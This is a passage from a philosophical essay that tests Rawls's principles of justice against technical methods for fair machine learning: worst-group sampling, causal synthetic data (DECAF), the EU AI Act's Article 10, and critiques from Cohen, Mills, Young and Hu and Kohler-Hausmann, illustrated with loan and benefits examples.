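The final model averages all the intermediate models. For simple models such as logistic regression, the researchers prove that the worst group's expected error exceeds the lowest achievable level by at most a/√T + b, where T is the number of rounds. Running 100 times as many rounds cuts the first term to a tenth. The second term depends on the comparison records, especially those from the group with the fewest, so more rounds can't make up for having only 30 records from some group.

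In one test, Abernethy and colleagues predicted whether diabetes patients would return to hospital from 101,766 records, with age groups as the groups to protect. Their method reduced errors for the two oldest groups, compared with ordinary training, on records the model had not seen. It performed about as well as earlier worst-group training objectives.

A group with few records may look well served by chance. Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, therefore add an allowance for uncertainty. In a simplified version of their rule, the program samples from the group with the highest value of

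average error + c/√(number of records).

With c = 1, a group with an error of 0.30 after 400 records has a value of 0.35, and a group with an error of 0.28 after 100 records has a value of 0.38. The program samples the second group, even though its measured error is lower.

Shekhar and colleagues tested the approach by training a network to classify photographs of faces from five ethnic groups as male or female. Accuracy for the worst-served group averaged 94.6 percent with adaptive sampling, 93.3 percent with the data set's natural proportions and 91.9 percent with equal numbers from every group. Under the difference principle, an unequal arrangement would be preferable in a case like this, because equal representation gave the worst-served group the lowest accuracy of the three.

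In Shekhar and colleagues' test on UCI Adult, the model was least accurate for white men, who made up 63 percent of the records, so an adaptive program would collect still more records of a comparatively well-off group. The extra records would not have helped much, because the worst group's accuracy levelled off at about 80 percent under every sampling scheme. They also propose a version that favours groups whose accuracy is still improving. In a simulation, this version raised the better-served group's accuracy by four percentage points and left the worst group's about the same, a result that resembles leximin.

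Collecting more records does not correct a bad label. Abernethy and colleagues warn that their approach assumes accurate labels, and give the example of arrest records that reflect racially biased policing. If cost is the label, a program trained on more records of Black patients would predict their spending more accurately but still understate their needs. If a bank's form counts only full-time jobs, a thousand more women's files would still leave out part-time jobs.

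Neither paper discusses who is harmed by collecting the data, but a Rawlsian standard would have to. To learn whether people it usually refuses would repay, a bank has to lend to some of them. If it made 100 trial loans to applicants with a 64 percent chance of repaying, about 36 would probably default and damage their credit records, while later applicants would benefit from what the bank learned. The arrangement would fit the difference principle better if the bank absorbed these losses, for example by not telling credit agencies about defaults on trial loans.

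### Whose judgements become labels

Some labels record an event, such as a missed payment, while others record the judgement of an annotator, someone paid to label examples. Tang and colleagues' requirements do not cover annotators, so we have to infer any demands on annotation from Rawls's principles.

How labels should be produced depends largely on whether there is a right answer apart from the annotators' opinions. When doctors mark scans that show a tumour, there is an independent criterion, and a company should choose the doctors who are right most often. When readers mark comments as offensive, there may be no fact beyond how people react. The label could then be a matter of pure procedure, with a comment counting as offensive because a fairly chosen panel judged it to be. The panel would actually have to vote, and a company could not replace it with a language model's prediction of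 the result.

The make-up of the panel also matters. Suppose a comment mocks a minority, and 10 of the 100 panel members belong to it. Eight of those 10 find the comment offensive, as do 20 of the other 90. A majority vote gives the label "not offensive", although most of the panel members from the minority disagree. Rawls's principles don't settle which voting rule to use. A company could use the difference principle to justify giving the minority's votes extra weight, but only if the minority is among the least advantaged and the extra weight benefits them.

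Annotators may be among the least advantaged. Tang and colleagues' rule averages the predictions that the least advantaged people receive, so it gives no weight to annotators who receive none. It leaves out a person who earns $3 an hour labelling loan files and never applies for a loan, even if every applicant is better off than that person. Rawls would count this person if their lifetime prospects placed them in the lowest income class.

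Rawls would not necessarily condemn the annotator's wage, since under just institutions pay can be just because it results from a fair procedure. The annotator's complaint is strongest if poor schooling and weak labour laws left them with no reasonable alternative. A legislature could then respond with better training or a minimum wage, which no change to the bank's model would provide.

### Generating records with edges removed

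An institution that can't publish its records for privacy reasons can release artificial ones with similar statistics, and it can alter the process that generates them. *DECAF* (van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that does this with a causal graph. Each variable has its own small network, which generates a value from the variable's direct causes and random noise. For the bank, the program would generate a person's sex and education, then a work history, then repayment. During training, another network learns to distinguish the artificial records from real ones, and the generators adjust to make this harder.

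To remove an edge, the analyst leaves the trained networks alone and feeds one of them a surrogate value:

- Edge intact: work history = G(sex, education, noise)
- Edge removed: work history = G(surrogate, education, noise)

The surrogate can be a random draw for each record, a fixed value for everyone, or the value that maximises some feature. The surrogate closely resembles Tang and colleagues' reference point. The artificial woman is still a woman in the published table, but the program may have generated her career as if she were a man. Because the program supplies fresh noise, people with the same education have different careers. The table therefore keeps the individual variation that Tang and colleagues' equations discard.

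Removing the objectionable edge may change nothing for real applicants. If the bank removes the edge from sex to work history, the artificial women and men have similar work histories, but repayment depends on education and work history as before. A model trained on the table learns the original formula, 0.50 + 0.02 × education + 0.03 × work, and the real woman with four years of each still scores 70 percent.

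van Breugel and colleagues avoid this problem by judging fairness on the real population. They prove that a model trained on the artificial data will give women and men the same distribution of predictions if the analyst removes every edge that links the label to a variable related to sex in the real data. For the bank, this is the edge from work history to repayment. Suppose that the surrogate is a random draw from work histories that average five years. Everyone with four years of education then scores 0.50 + 0.08 + 0.15 = 73 percent. With a cut-off of 75 percent, the bank refuses the woman again and now also refuses the man who originally got a loan.

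A fixed surrogate of six years would give them both 76 percent, as Tang and colleagues' method does. But Tang and colleagues would have reason to object to either version, because both remove an edge the analyst considered neutral. Removing it also eliminates education's influence through work history, so each extra year of education adds only 2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 under their method.

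van Breugel and colleagues tested their program on UCI Adult by training a model on artificial records and applying it to real ones. The gap in the table is the difference between women and men in the share predicted to have high incomes. The ranking score is the chance that the model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, so 0.5 amounts to guessing.

| Training data | Gap | Ranking score |
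|---|---|---|
| Original records | 0.180 | 0.807 |
| Artificial, no edges removed | 0.198 | 0.781 |
| Artificial, direct influence of sex removed | 0.054 | 0.765 |
| Artificial, influence through accepted factors kept | 0.039 | 0.769 |
| Artificial, all influence of sex removed | 0.001 | 0.672 |

On the same data set, Tang and colleagues' method, with reference points on the edges from sex and marital status to income, narrows the gap between men's and women's approval rates by only about nine percentage points, because approvals rise among men as well as women. This estimate weights their results by the shares of low and high earners. The two experiments used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it reflects a difference in aims. DECAF can equalise approval rates at any level, whereas Tang and colleagues try to raise predictions for women and may leave a gap.

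The ranking scores may understate the value of DECAF's data, because the recorded incomes can reflect discrimination. In a second experiment, van Breugel and colleagues took real credit records and changed some approvals to refusals for one ethnic group, so that they could test models against the original decisions. This introduced a causal link from ethnicity to approval. Predictions got worse as they added more bias if they left the link in place, but once they removed it, models predicted the original decisions better than models trained on data from an earlier fair generator.

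Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, extended the approach to nine generators in 2,520 runs on UCI Adult and COMPAS. Removing edges reduced the average gap in every family of generators. They say a new type, causal diffusion, produces the fairest data. On UCI Adult, removing all influence of the protected features reduced its gap from 0.159 to 0.025, but the ranking score fell from 0.805 to 0.493, which is no better than guessing. A model that guesses will usually treat groups alike, so this small gap is weak evidence of fairness. Keeping the influence that runs through accepted factors left a gap of 0.039 and a ranking score of 0.622.

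Golob and colleagues argue that a publisher who edits the generator doesn't have to rely on later users, who might drop a correction to their own models. Tang and colleagues' method does rely on them, because whoever runs the model has to apply the reference points. But it is easier to revise, because a bank that changes its mind about an edge can change its next prediction, while a publisher can't recall a table that others have already used.

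Synthetic records also cannot meet Rawls's requirement that a fair process actually take place. A generated record of a woman with six years of work does not come from any real employment, fair or unfair. It may help a bank make better decisions about real women, but it does not make those decisions just in the way that the results of a fair labour market would be.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

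The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets legal duties for the data used to develop AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, these include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so the Act would cover the bank's model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a starting date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law regulates.

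Article 10 regulates both how developers produce a data set and the quality of the finished data set, but not the distribution of loans. Developers must use suitable practices for collecting, annotating and labelling data. They must state what they assume the data measure, look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps against them. The finished data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. In Rawls's terms this is imperfect procedural justice, because there is a standard for good data but no procedure that is sure to meet it. Article 10 does not require developers to benefit the least advantaged, and although it regulates annotation, it does not set annotators' pay.

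The duty to state assumptions would help with a label such as health care cost. A developer would have to write down that spending is being used to measure need, and a reviewer could challenge that assumption. The duty would help the refused loan applicant less, because her file is accurate. If employers across the country favour men, a representative data set will show women with shorter careers. She would have to rely on the duty to look for bias, and on whether EU law prohibits the resulting discrimination.

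Sampling by ethnic group would require developers to know people's ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. Orrick reports that the Omnibus has widened the legal basis for some data processing that aims to detect bias. Synthetic data with edges removed, such as a table in which women and men have equal careers, may reduce bias but are less representative of the population the bank lends to. The bank would have to justify that difference by the purpose of its model.

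## Whether principles for a whole society can govern one system

Rawls wrote his principles for a whole society, whereas a law such as the AI Act regulates one system at a time. In *Distributive Justice: Some Addenda*, Rawls (1968) said that the principles were "not meant for more limited associations" or for small-scale everyday situations, and that how far they held there had yet to be considered. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) was more definite about the difference principle. He called it a macro principle, "not a micro principle", and did not intend it to settle how a doctor should treat patients or a university its students. A bank choosing among loan applicants looks like a similar case.

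An essay from the Prindle Institute (2026) starts from Rawls's focus on the basic structure and argues that some unfairness may always be built into algorithms because of how they work. But that focus supports only the weaker conclusion that if Rawls's principles don't apply to a bank's model, they can't show whether the model is fair.

### Why Rawls limited the principles

In 1968 Rawls gave several reasons for limiting his principles to a whole society. In small-scale cases people know a great deal about the individuals involved, and their moral principles often conflict. He gave lifeboat cases as an extreme example and doubted that they always have a satisfactory answer. He expected the justice of a whole society to be an easier question, because people can approach it through general facts about politics, economics and psychology. A lender with 300 applications and enough money for 100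 loans is closer to the lifeboat case, because it is dividing a given stock among known people, which Rawls would class as allocative justice.

Rawls pointed out that a social system shapes what people want, so a society choosing between systems has to consider which wants each would encourage. A lender, by contrast, can assume that its applicants want loans.

Rawls also limited whose point of view counts. He wrote that people assessing the criminal law should consider the positions of citizens and income classes, and need not consider that of a representative convicted felon. Similarly, the people a bank's model refuses do not form a single social position, since they may include a cleaner with no savings and a surgeon with gambling debts. A rule that maximised the average benefit to "the refused" would treat these two as equally disadvantaged.

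The limit protects the difference principle from some awkward cases. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi imagined someone choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and a much better one in Chicago that requires a flight. The plane might crash, so a rule of avoiding the worst possible outcome favours the New York job. Rawls could set this example aside without mentioning scale, because it concerns a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and he described that rule and his criterion for distribution as "two very different things".

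Another of Harsanyi's examples is harder to dismiss. A doctor has one dose of an antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. If the doctor must favour the worse-off patient, the dose goes to the one who will soon die anyway. To avoid this result, Rawls has to limit the difference principle to large-scale cases. Harsanyi replied that scale is irrelevant, since a whole society can face the same choice when it divides its medical budget. Rawls could answer that, even then, the difference principle compares the lifetime prospects of social classes and leaves the choice between patients to other principles.

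Neither Harsanyi's position nor Rawls's helps an engineer who wants to apply the difference principle to one model, because the principle gives bad answers at every scale on Harsanyi's view and does not apply to a single model on Rawls's.

### An excuse for serving the easiest users first

Jørgensen and Søgaard argued in 2023 that AI researchers' usual Rawlsian standard, which judges a technology by the group it serves worst, is too permissive. Developers can use it to defend building for the easiest customers first. In one of their examples, a Danish speech recogniser trained on people aged 20 to 30 from the largest cities worked very badly for everyone else. Its developer can argue that young users give quick feedback, which speeds up development and eventually benefits everybody.

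Testing the product on a representative sample of its current users may not reveal that it serves some people badly, because those people tend to stop using it. Jørgensen and Søgaard therefore prefer a more egalitarian principle, adapted from the philosopher Kai Nielsen, that would require roughly equal performance across groups.

Rawls's own principle is stricter than this excuse suggests, because it requires the least advantaged to actually gain. Jørgensen and Søgaard report little evidence that early work for young city-dwellers helps anyone else. The excuse is hard to refute mainly because the standard covers only one product. Comparing this year's error rates can't test a promise of eventual benefits, and those rates don't measure benefit in Rawls's sense anyway.

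### When local choices add up badly

Even with a proper measure of benefit, institutions that apply the difference principle separately can leave everyone worse off. Suppose a bank and a housing agency serve the same two people, A and B. Each institution can give both people 4 units of benefit, written (4, 4), or choose an unequal option, which is (3, 9) for the bank and (9, 3) for the agency. Each picks the option that gives its worst-off person the most, so both choose (4, 4). A and B then receive 8 units each in total, but they would have received 12 each if both institutions had chosen the unequal option.

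| Choices | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| Both equal | 8 | 8 |
| Only the bank unequal | 7 | 13 |
| Only the agency unequal | 13 | 7 |
| Both unequal | 12 | 12 |

A and B get 8 each when they could have had 12 each. Neither institution can fix this alone, because if the bank switches to (3, 9) and the agency does not change, A drops to 7. A bank that cared about people's totals would be right to keep (4, 4) unless it expected the agency to switch as well. The improvement requires an agreement between them or a body with authority over both, such as a legislature. This is a practical reason to apply the principle to institutions together.

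Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, argues that many proposals for Rawlsian fairness in AI apply the difference principle separately in each situation where a program makes decisions. These proposals tacitly assume, wrongly in Franke's view, that satisfying the principle in every part of a society satisfies it in the whole.

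A response, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), uses examples and simulations to argue that applying the difference principle locally is not enough to make a society fair. It suggests that taxing billionaires or introducing a universal basic income might do more, and criticises the limits of Rawlsian political philosophy more generally.

How much harm local choices do depends on whether the same people keep losing. Suppose ten institutions each choose between giving everyone 4 units and giving half the people 3 and the other half 9. If all ten choose equality, everyone ends up with 40. If all ten choose inequality and chance decides separately each time who gets 9, people average 60. A person ends up with less than 40 only if they get 9 no more than once, which has a probability of 11 in 1,024, or about 1 percent. But if the same half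 loses every time, its members end up with 30 and the others with 90, so the losers would have been better off if all ten institutions had chosen equality.

The second pattern is probably closer to the cases that worry fairness researchers. If employers pass a woman over, her bank, landlord and insurer may all treat her worse as a result. Franke's argument still shows that local maximin is not guaranteed to work, but it gives less reason to expect harm in these cases.

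Taxes could do better than local equality even when the same people keep losing. If a legislature took 30 units from each winner and delivered 20 of them to each loser, winners would have 60 and losers 50, and both would be better off than with the 40 they would get under local equality. This supports the response's preference for taxes and a basic income. But if an institution chooses inequality on the assumption that taxes will repair it, and the legislature fails to act, the losers are left with 30.

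### What happens to the two requirements

Tang and colleagues' rule for reference points gives a different result because the analyst names the least advantaged group in advance. Suppose the bank and the housing agency both name A's group. The bank keeps (4, 4), because A would get only 3 under the other option, and the agency chooses (9, 3). The totals are 13 for A and 7 for B. If A and B are otherwise equal, B is now the worse off of the two and has less than either would have had if both institutions had chosen equality.

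Now suppose A starts six units behind because of poor schooling. The final positions are then 7 and 7, and every other combination in the table leaves somebody with 6 or less. Naming the group in advance can therefore work well if its members are worse off across their whole lives. The analyst needs evidence from outside the system to know whether they are. A lender's records, for example, cover only people who applied to it, so they may leave out the poorest people in the city.

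Institutions that act separately can more easily meet Requirement I, fair equality of opportunity. If each one gives equally talented and willing people the same expected benefit, whatever their social origin, those people's expected totals are also the same, because an expected total is the sum of the expected benefits. The institutions therefore do not have to coordinate.

Even if every institution meets this demanding condition, some people may not get enough to live on. Requirement II was supposed to add a concern for the least advantaged, but each institution can satisfy it without society as a whole satisfying it.

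### Three systems and the microcosm claim

The scope objection is stronger for some systems than for others. Three invented systems illustrate the range:

| System | What it affects | What a refused person can do |
|---|---|---|
| A small lender's model | 500 loans a year in one city | Apply to a lender that uses a different model |
| A credit score used by most lenders | Mortgages, car loans and business loans across the country | Look for one of the few lenders that ignore the score |
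| A state benefits system | Who receives income support, and how much | Appeal to the state |

When lenders share a score, a reliable borrower is more likely to be refused by all of them, even if the error rate is no higher. If three lenders use models whose errors are independent, and each wrongly refuses 20 percent of reliable borrowers, the chance that all three refuse a given reliable borrower is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. If all three rely on one score with the same error rate, the chance is 20 percent.

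Tang and colleagues claim that automated decision-making is a microcosm of social institutions. This is partly true of the small lender's model, which applies general rules to people in different circumstances and gives them unequal results. But a chess club's ranking system does the same, and neither shapes people's lives deeply and from the start, as the basic structure of society does.

The shared credit score has large effects on people's lives, which is a reason to apply principles of justice to it whether or not it resembles a social institution. The benefits system is a social institution, so it does not need to qualify as a miniature of one. The microcosm claim is therefore too weak to justify applying the principles to the small lender, and it adds nothing to the case for applying them to the credit score or the benefits system.

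The claim is more plausible for the process that generates the data than for a model. The schools, labour market and family arrangements that shaped the refused woman's file belong to the basic structure, and Rawls's principles apply to them directly. But those principles require better schools and fairer employment law. It takes a further argument to show that a bank has to satisfy them by changing its model's inputs.

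### Cohen's case against the limit

The philosopher G. A. Cohen rejected the limit itself, most fully in *Where the Action Is* (1997) and *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008). In part of his argument, he takes the difference principle for granted and considers what it would require of people who believe in it. Leary (2022), in *Incentives, Structures and Ethos*, calls this an internal critique.

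Suppose a surgeon could do the same work for $150,000 a year without hardship but threatens to work fewer hours unless the state pays $300,000. The state agrees because poor patients would suffer if it refused. The high salary now benefits the least advantaged, but only because of the surgeon's threat. Cohen argued that someone who sincerely accepted the difference principle could not justify this demand to the least advantaged.

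Cohen also thought that Rawls had no consistent way to limit his principles to institutions. If institutions matter because they deeply affect people's lives, then customs and personal choices that affect lives as deeply, such as how couples divide childcare, should matter too. If only legally enforced rules count, Rawls needs some reason other than their deep effects. The woman's two missing years of work could result from legal choices by employers and family members, and on Cohen's view those choices can still be unjust.

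This argument would apply to all three systems. A small lender that charges poor borrowers 18 percent interest, when 12 percent would cover its costs and a reasonable profit, is in much the same position as the surgeon. The company that sells the credit score and the officials who run the benefits system would also have to consider how their choices affect the worst off.

Defenders of Rawls have replied that justice should apply to public rules. In *Incentives, Inequality, and Publicity* (1998), Andrew Williams argued that principles of justice must govern conduct that people can check, and it is hard to tell whether a surgeon is asking for too much. This reply would be a weaker defense of a lender's model than of the surgeon, because an auditor can inspect the model's reference points and test their effects.

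Cohen's argument still doesn't lead to Requirement II. It gives people a duty to consider the worst off in society, and a lender that maximised the predictions of its own worst-off applicants could fail in that duty, as the bank and the housing agency did. Accepting the argument would also require Tang and colleagues to give up much of their starting point. Cohen thought that a distribution could be unjust even when everyone obeyed the rules of well-designed institutions. This implies a standard for judging distributions apart from the procedure, and pure procedural justice holds that no such standard exists.

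### AI inside the basic structure

Iason Gabriel accepts that Rawls's principles apply only to the basic structure of society, but argues that some AI systems are part of that structure. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (*Daedalus*, 2022), he describes the basic structure as a combination of social and technical systems that AI increasingly shapes. He argues that AI used in those contexts must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst off.

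The benefits system is clearly part of the basic structure, since it determines whether people with no other income can pay for food and rent. The small lender's model is not, as long as refused applicants have real alternatives. The credit score is harder to classify because a private company owns it. *On Rawlsian Contractualism and the Private Law* describes a conventional view that limits the basic structure roughly to constitutional liberties and to taxes and transfers. On that view, other principles would govern contract and property law, and the credit score would probably fall outside the basic structure.

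That article disputes the conventional view. Samuel Freeman's *A Response* (2024) also holds that the difference principle covers much of property and contract law, though not all of the law on compensation for injuries. This seems right for credit. The score has power because the law lets lenders share people's payment records, refuse applicants based on a number and enforce the resulting debts. A legislature could change any of these rules, so it is accountable for their effects on people's prospects.

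Rawls judged institutions together, so a system that belongs to the basic structure need not satisfy the difference principle on its own. A sales tax takes a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich, but it can be part of a just set of institutions if it pays for clinics and schools that help the poor more than the tax costs them. A benefits system also has to be judged alongside the taxes that pay for it and the wages people could otherwise earn.

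Tang and colleagues' rule for reference points would be a poor guide here. Suppose a benefits system has $100 million to share equally among 100,000 people who qualify, so each receives $1,000. An analyst finds reference points that raise the predicted eligibility of the least advantaged group, and the system then also approves 25,000 people who do not qualify. Each payment falls to $800, so the people who depend on the payments lose a fifth of them even though the predictions have become more favourable.

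Benefit claimants are also not the same group as Rawls's least advantaged, who take a full part in social cooperation. A low-paid worker who claims no benefits would count as one of the least advantaged but may never appear in the benefits system's records. People who could work but refuse to when work is plentiful would not count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, Rawls thought they must support themselves somehow. Other principles would have to cover some of the people who do appear in the records.

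Much of what matters to claimants may lie outside the model. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people, so we have to examine the organisation and politics around it. With the same model predictions, a claimant who is wrongly rejected may get the money within a week if the appeals office works well, or lose their home if an appeal takes a year.

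Gabriel's argument is the most promising way to extend both of Tang and colleagues' requirements to a single system, and the benefits system is the clearest case. Fair equality of opportunity would apply, for example, to how the system pays for training or childcare. The difference principle would apply in a changed form, requiring the legislature to compare whole schemes of taxes and benefits by the lifetime prospects of the lowest class. If the conventional view of private law is wrong, the same argument would extend both requirements to the shared credit score, and the legislature would compare different rules for credit.

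Rawls's principles would apply to the small lender only through the law. A legislature could study how a common reference point for the effect of sex on work history would change interest rates, defaults and the number of loans, and then require every lender in the country to use it. This would be a decision about the basic structure, made with an authority to coordinate lenders that none of them has alone. The small lender would have to follow the rule but would not have to work out for itself what the difference principle requires.

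## Unjust starting conditions, and sex and race as causes

Even a benefits system or a national credit score, where Rawls's principles most plausibly apply, is trained on records from an unjust society. Rawls worked out his principles for a well-ordered society, in which institutions are just and nearly everyone complies with them. The refused loan applicant's file reflects a labour market in which some employers discriminate illegally and others follow unfair rules.

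### Ideal and non-ideal theory

Rawls used the term "ideal theory" for the study of a well-ordered society. Ideal theory describes perfect justice, and people can judge existing institutions by how far they fall short of that ideal. Non-ideal theory concerns what to do when institutions are unjust or people don't comply. Rawls thought its aim should be to find steps towards the ideal that are morally permissible, politically feasible and likely to succeed.

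The philosopher Charles Mills attacked this approach in *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* (2005). He complained that Rawls's theory didn't address historical slavery, and argued that theories that begin by leaving out oppression tend to serve the people who benefit from that oppression. If a man has no savings because lenders refused his grandparents mortgages on account of their race, a bank can't work out what to do with his application from a description of a society where this never happened.

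In a 2010 Rawlsian reply, A. John Simmons argued that Rawls never meant non-ideal theory to remove injustices one at a time, because removing one can make a just society harder to reach. For instance, a ban on postcodes in credit scores would end one unfair practice, but lenders might respond by closing their branches in poor districts. Someone with a clear idea of fair opportunity could see that the result was not progress.

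In *Justice and AI Fairness* (*Edukacja Filozoficzna*, 2025), Silva concludes from this reply that Rawls's theory would sometimes forbid ending discrimination. The example adapts a lesson by the Iowa schoolteacher Jane Elliott, who told her class that blue-eyed children were better than brown-eyed ones. Silva imagines that Elliott gets used to ignoring the brown-eyed side of the room, so that a clever girl called Suzy can never get her attention. On Silva's reading, Rawls's theory would forbid ending this discrimination if doing so would lead the blue-eyed children to attack the others.

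This reading underestimates Rawls's first condition, that a step towards justice must be morally permissible. Sacrificing Suzy isn't justified just because it would work, although Simmons admits that Rawls was vague about the conditions. Silva also objects that Rawls would call the classroom unjust only because it doesn't satisfy his two principles. But it fails them because of the discrimination, which denies Suzy the opportunities of an equally talented and willing blue-eyed child. Mills's complaint is harder to answer when it concerns repair. Rawls's principles can explain why the man's lack of savings is unjust, but they don't settle whether his bank, the lenders who refused his grandparents or the government should do something about it.

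### When closing a gap does harm

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, argue that most technical work on fairness is ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers imagine a fair state, such as equal approval rates for women and men, measure how far a model is from it, and adjust the model to reduce the distance. But a gap can have many causes, and closing it directly may make matters worse. In an example they take from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, ending affirmative action may not bring a society closer to justice, even though nobody in a perfectly just society would need to consider race. Where past treatment still affects people's chances, ignoring race may preserve those effects.

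Lipton and other colleagues had found a similar problem in data on graduate admissions to a computer science programme. They studied methods that train a model to admit women and men at equal rates without letting it use the applicant's sex. The model favoured applicants in subfields that attract more women. In an invented example of this problem, a department with 60 places at first admits 15 percent of applicants in human-computer interaction and 40 percent in machine learning. To equalise the overall rates for women and men without using sex, it has to admit 30 percent in both fields.

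| Field | Women applying | Men applying | Women admitted, before → after | Men admitted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-computer interaction | 60 | 20 | 9 → 18 | 3 → 6 |
| Machine learning | 40 | 80 | 16 → 12 | 32 → 24 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 25 → 30 | 35 → 30 |

The gap between women and men disappears, but four fewer women get places in machine learning, which has the smaller share of women. Later applicants also have less reason to choose that field.

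Tang and colleagues' method would avoid this result if the analyst objected only to an edge from sex to admission, because the applicant's field would keep its fitted influence. If the analyst objected to the edge from field to admission, the method would assign every applicant the same field. If applicants in the two fields were otherwise alike, the 60 places would again go to 30 percent of the applicants in each field, and the women in machine learning would lose out in the same way.

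Fazelpour and Lipton also reinterpret the mathematical conflict between fairness measures. A lender controls its own predictions, but not people's group membership, their other characteristics or whether they repay. If it can't satisfy every measure at once, this shows only that one institution can't remove every disparity by itself. The lender still has to decide which disparity to address, and a description of the ideal doesn't rank the disparities.

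Some of this criticism does not apply to Tang and colleagues. They ask what caused a gap before trying to remove it, and they consider unfairness based on height, which Fazelpour and Lipton say the usual measures overlook. But the question of responsibility remains. If sex affects schooling and schooling affects hiring, a causal graph can record both steps without showing how much of the result an employer should correct. In the loan example, the bank uses a reference point to score the woman as though employers had treated her fairly, but the method does not explain why the bank should bear the cost.

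Some injustices don't involve a comparison between people. Fazelpour and Lipton describe a judge who treats all defendants equally but wrongs them all by denying them parole, whatever the details of their cases. Because the decision never varies, none of the defendants' characteristics cause it, so a causal graph would have no edge from those characteristics to the decision for an analyst to object to.

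Anderson's alternative is to start from a complaint, find out what causes the problem, and then ask who can and should change it. Ideals still matter, but as hypotheses about what would help, and people should revise them if they don't work. A bank could test a reference point this way by using "man" on the edge from sex to work history for a trial group of borrowers, then checking after two years whether the women it accepted were better off.

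### Injustice without a faulty step

Silva thinks the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young offers a better account of biased AI than Rawls does. Young argued that much racism and sexism consists of habits that people follow without being able to explain them, such as whom they interrupt or feel uneasy around. In later work she extended her account to tastes and preferences that reflect social position. For example, a white middle-class couple may look for a flat where people like them live. Their choice breaks no rule, but when thousands of couples make it, neighbourhoods stay divided by race and class.

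Small differences of this kind can add up. Suppose getting a loan involves five stages: a good school, a qualification, an interview, a permanent job and the bank's approval. At each stage, people who grew up in a poor district succeed 90 percent as often as others who reach it. Their chance of passing all five is then 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, of other people's. Each difference might have an innocent explanation, such as a neighbour mentioning a vacancy.

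An analyst who looks at each stage separately might find none of them objectionable. The method of Tang and colleagues would then set no reference points, and the model would return its ordinary forecast. Requirement II wouldn't change this, because it works only through the choice of reference points. People whose disadvantage comes from many small steps may therefore get no help, however badly off they are.

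Tang and colleagues allow an objectionable component to be part of a path, so the analyst could object to the whole chain. But their algorithm resets edges, and the analyst would have to choose which edge to reset. Resetting the edge from district to school makes the model replace each person's later records with predictions. Resetting the last edge makes it ignore whether the applicant has a permanent job. Either change blocks the influence along the chain, and if no single stage is at fault, it is hard to see a reason to prefer one change over the other. Tang and colleagues criticised earlier methods for leaving a similar choice unexplained.

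Ferrara describes a technical parallel in networks, where a program that recommends contacts or routes can create unequal visibility because of how existing connections interact with the program's goal. Correcting biased records or inaccurate predictions may therefore not be enough to prevent this.

Young thought ordinary habits were open to criticism. Silva emphasises Young's interest in consciousness-raising, in which people meet to compare experiences and find words for them. Women had long put up with sexual remarks at work that others dismissed as flirting. After comparing experiences, they began to call this sexual harassment, which made it harder for men to plead ignorance. Similarly, people denied parole may each blame bad luck until they discuss their cases.

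Such meetings could provide some of the guidance on objectionable edges that Tang and colleagues admit they need. An edge that everyone had considered neutral might look unfair once people had named the practice behind it. Silva goes further and suggests, less convincingly, that developers could rely on these meetings instead of collecting sensitive data. If 20 people from one community meet and all have been denied parole, they can't tell whether that is unusual without checking records of how many other prisoners were denied it. The meeting could still help people decide what to look for in those records.

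### Whether sex is a separate cause

Even if everyone agreed on which edges were objectionable, the method would still assume that an analyst can change the influence of sex along one edge and leave everything else alone. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) reject this assumption in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, arguing that sex and some of its supposed effects are not separate things. This objection goes further than the problem of feedback, which Tang and colleagues acknowledge.

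They distinguish causes from constituents. A thrown rock causes a window to break, and the throw comes first. A water molecule consists of two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom bonded together, so the atoms don't cause the molecule in this way. Social categories can also have constituents. We could draw a graph with an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass", and a Catholic can stay at home on Sundays. But if all Catholics gave up Mass and went to synagogue on Saturdays, Catholicism would be a different religion, and we could not assume that being Catholic would still affect, say, a job application in the same way.

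Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to the Berkeley admissions data, for which causal graphs have arrows from sex to career aims and choice of department. In their view, being steered towards some subjects and away from others is part of what it is to be a woman in our society. An analyst might ask how the university would treat women if they applied to mathematics as often as men. To calculate this, the analyst must assume that being a woman would mean the same in that world as in ours, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann see no reason to believe it would.

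Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex discrimination with the case of an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it is not the same kind of wrong as rejecting women. It would become comparable if society also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as a distinct type. They conclude that sex discrimination gets its special moral character from the practices that causal graphs depict as separate effects of sex.

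The example shows that these practices matter morally, but it doesn't prove that they are part of sex. Stealing $100 from a poor person is worse than stealing it from a rich one because the loss does more harm, but that harm is not part of the theft. Someone could likewise hold that sex is a biological trait, that it has caused a long pattern of disadvantage, and that this pattern makes further unequal treatment worse. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann acknowledge that a full defence of their view of social categories would need separate work.

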